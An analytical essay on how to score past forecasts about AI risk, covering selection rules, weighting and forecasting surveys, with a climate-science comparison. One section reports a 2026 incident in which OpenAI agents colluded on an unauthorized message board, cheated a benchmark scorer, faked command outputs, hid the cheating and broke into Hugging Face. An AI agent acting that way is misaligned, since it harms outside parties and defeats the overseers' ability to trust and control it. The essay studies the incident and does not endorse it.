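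Kruel's experts clearly differed from Yudkowsky about the danger of AI. Most found it implausible that badly built AI would cause human extinction, and one, Pat Hayes, called the idea ludicrous. Readers of *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* liked that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson replaced the vague phrase "human-level" with a question about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. A reader at the time pointed out that Nilsson gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2050 and a 90% chance that it would then improve itself into superintelligence within five years, but put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.01%. He is therefore close to many pessimists on timelines but an optimist about the danger.

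The 2025 thread split in the same way. One reply agreed that Yudkowsky had been right about timelines but said he was wrong about almost everything else, including alignment. Another answered that it is too early to say he was wrong, because nobody yet knows how superhuman AI would work. The original commenter also thought that Legg and the roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast today's AI remarkably well. But the commenter thought nobody should have believed them beforehand, because dozens of equally confident people had been wrong, and didn't apply the same reasoning to Yudkowsky.

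### What Matthews counted

Matthews judges a community rather than one man, and his evidence comes from two periods. The older evidence concerns three people he talked with at an effective altruism conference in 2015: Chris Olah, then at Google; Amanda Askell, a doctoral student in philosophy; and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal. Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, Askell shaped the personality of its model Claude, and Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews thinks they bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important and were right.

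Matthews also mentions that he doesn't remember everyone he spoke to. People who later became prominent are easier to recall than people who gave up on AI two years later, so they are probably overrepresented among those he remembers. As he notes, Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full time in 2015. A person can also sensibly devote a career to an outcome they consider unlikely, just as a funder can with a grant. The success of these careers shows that AI became important, as Matthews credits them with seeing, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

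The only other evidence he offers from before 2020 is openness to a possibility, which is hard to score. He also names one group, the Extropians, whose speculation about the future went badly wrong. The Extropians were technological enthusiasts of the 1990s, and both Yudkowsky and Hanson took part in their mailing list. A reader who treats them as an earlier generation of the same community will find a much worse record than Matthews did.

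The newer part includes Cotra's and Wildeford's forecasts for 2025, made in an AI Digest survey of 421 people. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Cotra came third and Wildeford 14th. Matthews already trusted both of them, so he didn't simply pick the winners, but the survey also makes it possible to look at the median respondent. Most respondents were pessimists by ordinary standards. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

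| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
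| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median respondent predicted the benchmark results well, expected about half the revenue the companies reached, and overestimated public concern threefold. So Matthews's verdict doesn't depend entirely on his choice of two strong forecasters.

The verdict depends on which questions are chosen. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas during 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and about 0.12, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to show that pessimists can't forecast risk, particularly as OpenAI graded itself. But a critic who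 quoted only these three could use accurate figures to describe the same 421 people as no better than chance.

Epoch AI also found that people who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it to happen later. Success on one-year questions is therefore little help in deciding whose long-term forecast to believe.

Yudkowsky used Cotra's 2020 report to show that Open Philanthropy had been badly wrong about AI, while Matthews used her forecasts from 2024 to show that the people around Open Philanthropy had been right.

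### What had happened by late 2026

A fair comparison of selection rules holds the outcomes fixed while changing the texts. Three questions from the old dispute now have at least partial answers: how soon capable AI would arrive, whether AI would understand and follow ordinary intentions before it became dangerous, and whether capable AI would deceive people or act without permission.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reports in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that current AI agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. People still disagree about whether completing such tasks amounts to AGI, so forecasts of AGI have no agreed result.

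The best evidence on the other two comes from July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, and the three wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) describes what happened between 7 and 13 July in a summary of the same title.

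OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems in which an agent proves success by capturing a secret string called a flag. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its problem legitimately. It set up a message board on an internal server without permission, and within a few hours more than 50 other agents were posting there. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on every problem. But they mistakenly believed the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the rest. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined it, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

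The agents evidently understood that they weren't supposed to cheat, since they tried to hide it. Language models had been answering everyday moral questions sensibly since at least GPT-4 in 2023, so understanding came well before this sort of danger. But these agents still disobeyed their users, although most models do what users ask most of the time.

Whether the agents were deceptive depends on who was being deceived, since their main target was the scorer. METR's June report rates incidents separately for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness, meaning what it did to avoid detection. The July incident was extreme on overreach, but the evidence on deceptiveness is mixed. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false command outputs that agents had produced on purpose, though the ones the investigators saw were tests that anyone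 could easily spot. Greenblatt wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

Even here, a writer can pick the text that suits the conclusion. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the same transcripts and signed the same report, but a reader who saw only one of their two statements would get a very different impression of it.

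According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation, restricted it to one week of a two-month episode, and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days. Greenblatt says the two sides agreed on the scope, and that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and the report concedes that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

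A single incident also doesn't show how often such faults occur. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies. Nobody can use those cases to test Barnett and colleagues' claim that such faults are rare without knowing how many times agents ran without trouble. Companies also report incidents voluntarily, so the list of outcomes is itself a selected sample.

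### Four rules and three questions

This table shows the pessimists' results under each of the four selection rules. "No score" means that the text makes no checkable forecast or that the forecast's date has not yet come.

| Rule and text | How soon would capable AI come? | Would AI grasp and follow ordinary intentions first? | Would capable AI deceive or act without permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
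| Best-known author: Yudkowsky | Wrong: in 2001 he expected AI beyond human level by 2020 | Partly right: he expected understanding without obedience, but not such early skill with language | Partly right: agents broke rules and hid it, mostly from a scorer |
| Strongest version: *Superintelligence* | No score: no firm date | No score: good behaviour from weak systems fits the argument | Partly right: agents broke rules, but long before they could win |
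| Typical member: Ord's 2017 exercise in Oxford | No score: the middle date was 2034 | No score: he asked only about dates | No score: he asked only about dates |
| Acted-on view: Open Philanthropy in 2016 | No score before 2036 | No score: grants don't reveal a forecast | No score: grants don't reveal a forecast |

Eight of the twelve cells are empty. A critic can write a whole article using only the top left, and a defender can write one using only the right-hand column, without either discussing most of what the camp believed.

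Several entries change if the reader chooses a different text under the same rule. If the reader excludes Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast because it predates his pessimism, "wrong" becomes "no score", since he avoided firm dates afterwards. If the reader instead takes the acted-on view from early MIRI, which acted on the same forecast, the first column gets a second "wrong".

The right-hand cell for *Superintelligence* could be scored either way. Unlike the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the July agents disobeyed while people could still stop them. This supports the general worry that capable systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend, but it also fits the objection that weaker systems would give themselves away. OpenAI took about two months to notice, which weakens the objection. Early, visible misbehaviour is much less surprising if the reader takes Christiano's gradual account as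 the strongest pre-2020 version.

A typical member's median date is hard to score even once it arrives, because a median is a 50% forecast and gets the same Brier score whatever happens. The 10% and 90% dates are more useful. Kruel's experts gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025. Most people would judge that it had not arrived by then, which would give that forecast a score of 0.01.

The optimists' texts fill the table no better than the pessimists' do. Ng's remark about Mars and Etzioni's poll bear only on the first question, and Zador and LeCun's essay only on the third. Everything in the July transcripts can be explained without the instinct to dominate that Zador and LeCun denied machines would have. But the incident counts against their expectation that machines would serve the goals people set, though a defender could reply that OpenAI had in effect set the goal of passing the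 test. Nobody has proposed a text that shows what view the optimists acted on.

### Weights, dates and units

Once the cells have scores, somebody has to combine them. The weighted sum used earlier for probabilities works here too, with author i's score sᵢ in place of a probability:

verdict = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose a camp has five authors, and the shares of their checkable predictions that came true are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights the verdict is

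0.2 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.56

so the camp was right more often than not. Now suppose the first author is the famous one, and the reader gives that author 60% of the weight and the others 10% each:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.38

The camp is now wrong more often than not, although the predictions and outcomes are the same. The other four authors average 0.65, so the camp's weighted average falls below one half once the first author has more than a third of the weight. A reader who instead gives the last author 60% of the weight gets 0.68.

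People rarely state weights like these and usually set them by deciding what to count. If the famous author wrote 60 of the 100 texts and the other four authors wrote 10 each, a reader who counts people gets 0.56, and a reader who counts texts gets 0.38. Suppose also that each of the famous author's texts contains one checkable statement and each of the others' contains six. Every author then has 60 statements, so a reader who counts statements also gets 0.56.

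Anyone counting failed predictions must first decide what counts as a prediction. One writer, tired of hearing that AI safety advocates had "cried wolf", asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false. None of the replies met the writer's standard. Some cited proposals to regulate models above a certain size, including models that already existed and had done no great harm. The writer thought at least one of these thresholds was a mistake, but held that a call for caution isn't a prediction of disaster. That is reasonable, since people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. But a critic who counts each proposal as a prediction will find many failed predictions.

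Cut-off dates also affect the weights. Suppose the famous author made five predictions in youth, which all failed, and five later, two of which came true. Excluding the first five raises that author's score from 0.2 to 0.4. The equal-weight verdict then rises from 0.56 to 0.60, and the lopsided one from 0.38 to 0.50, exactly at the threshold. Yudkowsky's disowned work from before 2003 raises this problem in practice. At the other end, a cut-off at the start of 2020 removes every dated forecast that Matthews cites.

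The verdict also depends on its date. An article written in June 2026 could not have included the Hugging Face incident, and its entries in the last column might have leaned towards the optimists.

### Two collections built by rule

Readers can avoid some of these problems by collecting texts before asking what they show. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) analysed a large collection of published predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. They included people regardless of their view of the danger, and found little difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. It is hard to bias a collection like this toward a favourite author. However, readers can use it to answer only the first of the three questions, and it includes only people who were willing to name a date.

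*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the poll that Bostrom wrote with a colleague, instead sampled people by membership of named groups, such as everyone who had attended a particular conference. Anybody can check such a list, but it can include people one wouldn't expect. The 88 participants at one conference included about 15 from a workshop on philosophy and the Web, and some of those who didn't respond came from that workshop.

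Climate science offers an example. People who doubt global warming often claim that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. Fleck and Connolley (2008) complained that the debate over this claim had relied for years on "competing anecdotes". Each side could cite news articles, since in 1975 alone the New York Times published one reporting that major cooling might be ahead and another reporting signs of a warming trend.

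In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) replaced the anecdotes with a count. They searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal Nature and the scholarly database JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979, using terms that included "global warming", "global cooling" and "global temperature". They kept papers about climate change over decades to a century and left out those about possible causes that nobody clearly expected, such as a rise in volcanic eruptions. They classed a paper as neutral if it predicted no change, discussed warming and cooling without choosing between them, or said that too little was known.

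Of the 71 papers, 7 pointed to cooling, 20 were neutral and 44 pointed to warming. So about 10% supported cooling, the view that scientists had supposedly all held.

The result is convincing because it holds up under other ways of counting. Weighting each paper by how often other scientists cited it gives the cooling papers 12%, and adding up the citations that Peterson and colleagues list gives the warming papers about 73%. Changing the dates doesn't reverse the result either. If the count stops at the end of 1971, there are 3 cooling papers, 2 neutral and 5 warming. To find a consensus on cooling, one would have to count 1971 alone, when there were two cooling papers, one neutral and none on warming. One of those two, by Rasool and Schneider, attracted 144 citations, more than the combined total for the other cooling papers on the list, excluding the one from 1967. Treating it as representative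 would lead to the false conclusion that scientists agreed on cooling.

Peterson and colleagues also found a misleading quotation. James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, had quoted a 1972 report to show that the National Science Board expected the present warm period to end and lead into the next glacial age. He left out the words that put that age about 20,000 years away, and the next sentence, where the board said it was possible, or even likely, that human activity had already changed the pattern.

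Their method has weaknesses. They followed up references in the papers they found, which made the collection more complete but meant that nobody could reproduce it exactly by running the same searches. Connolley had already spent years arguing against the cooling story, so at least one of the people classifying papers expected a particular answer. They don't mention having anyone classify the papers independently as a check. A few doubtful classifications hardly matter when the margin is 44 to 7, but they could change the result if the margin were smaller.

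People were still repeating the old claim ten years after the count, and Kirtley (2018) answered them in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use*.

### Fixing the rules first

Someone could judge the pre-2020 dispute about AI in a similar way, with more safeguards because the margin is likely to be smaller. Before reading the texts for results, they should publish their rules for who belongs to each camp, which years count and where the texts come from. Membership should depend on something other than the predictions being tested, such as a signature on an open letter, a job at a named organization or a talk at a listed conference. Everyone can then see that a rule that includes Christiano or excludes the young Yudkowsky was chosen before anyone knew how that would affect the results.

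Next, two people should separately record the event, date and confidence of each text's predictions, or "no forecast" if it makes none. Ideally they would do this without knowing the outcomes, but anyone doing it in 2026 already knows some of them, such as that AI can write. A workable substitute is to remove names and dates, mix the two camps' statements, and ask only what would have to happen for each statement to be false. Someone else then looks up what happened.

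The two coders should report how often they agree, after allowing for luck. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder labels 30 of 100 statements as forecasts and 70 as something else, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 ≈ 0.52, which is much less impressive than 80%. Barnett and Bensinger drew opposite conclusions from one page of MIRI's agenda, so a low kappa on texts about human values wouldn't be surprising. It would be a finding in its own right, because a prediction that careful readers can't agree on isn't one that anybody can score.

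The last step is to repeat the calculation under rival rules. Four selection rules, two cut-off dates and three units of count give 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 verdicts, and an honest report includes all of them. The choice of texts hardly matters if 23 verdicts favour one camp, but it matters a great deal if they divide 13 to 11, in which case the reader should report which choice changes the result. The verdicts reuse the same texts, so they are not independent evidence and shouldn't be counted as votes.

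A language model may be an unreliable reader of the corpus, even though thousands of essays, posts and comments would be a lot for people to read. Luu had to overrule ChatGPT when he used it to find Zitron's predictions. Wijk told The Indian Express that the models METR used on the July transcripts were "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were supposed to be examining. A model that is swayed by each author in turn would be a poor judge of a dispute between them. Its training data also covers the outcomes, and it can recognize a famous essay even with the names removed.

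No procedure can recover what people kept to themselves. Even a careful count also over-represents whatever is easy to count. Climate scientists published their views in journals with searchable archives, whereas pessimists and optimists about AI argued in blog comments, talks and shared documents, many of which have disappeared. Dates and benchmark scores would dominate the surviving corpus, and arguments about whether people can control a machine more capable than themselves would mostly be classified as "no forecast".
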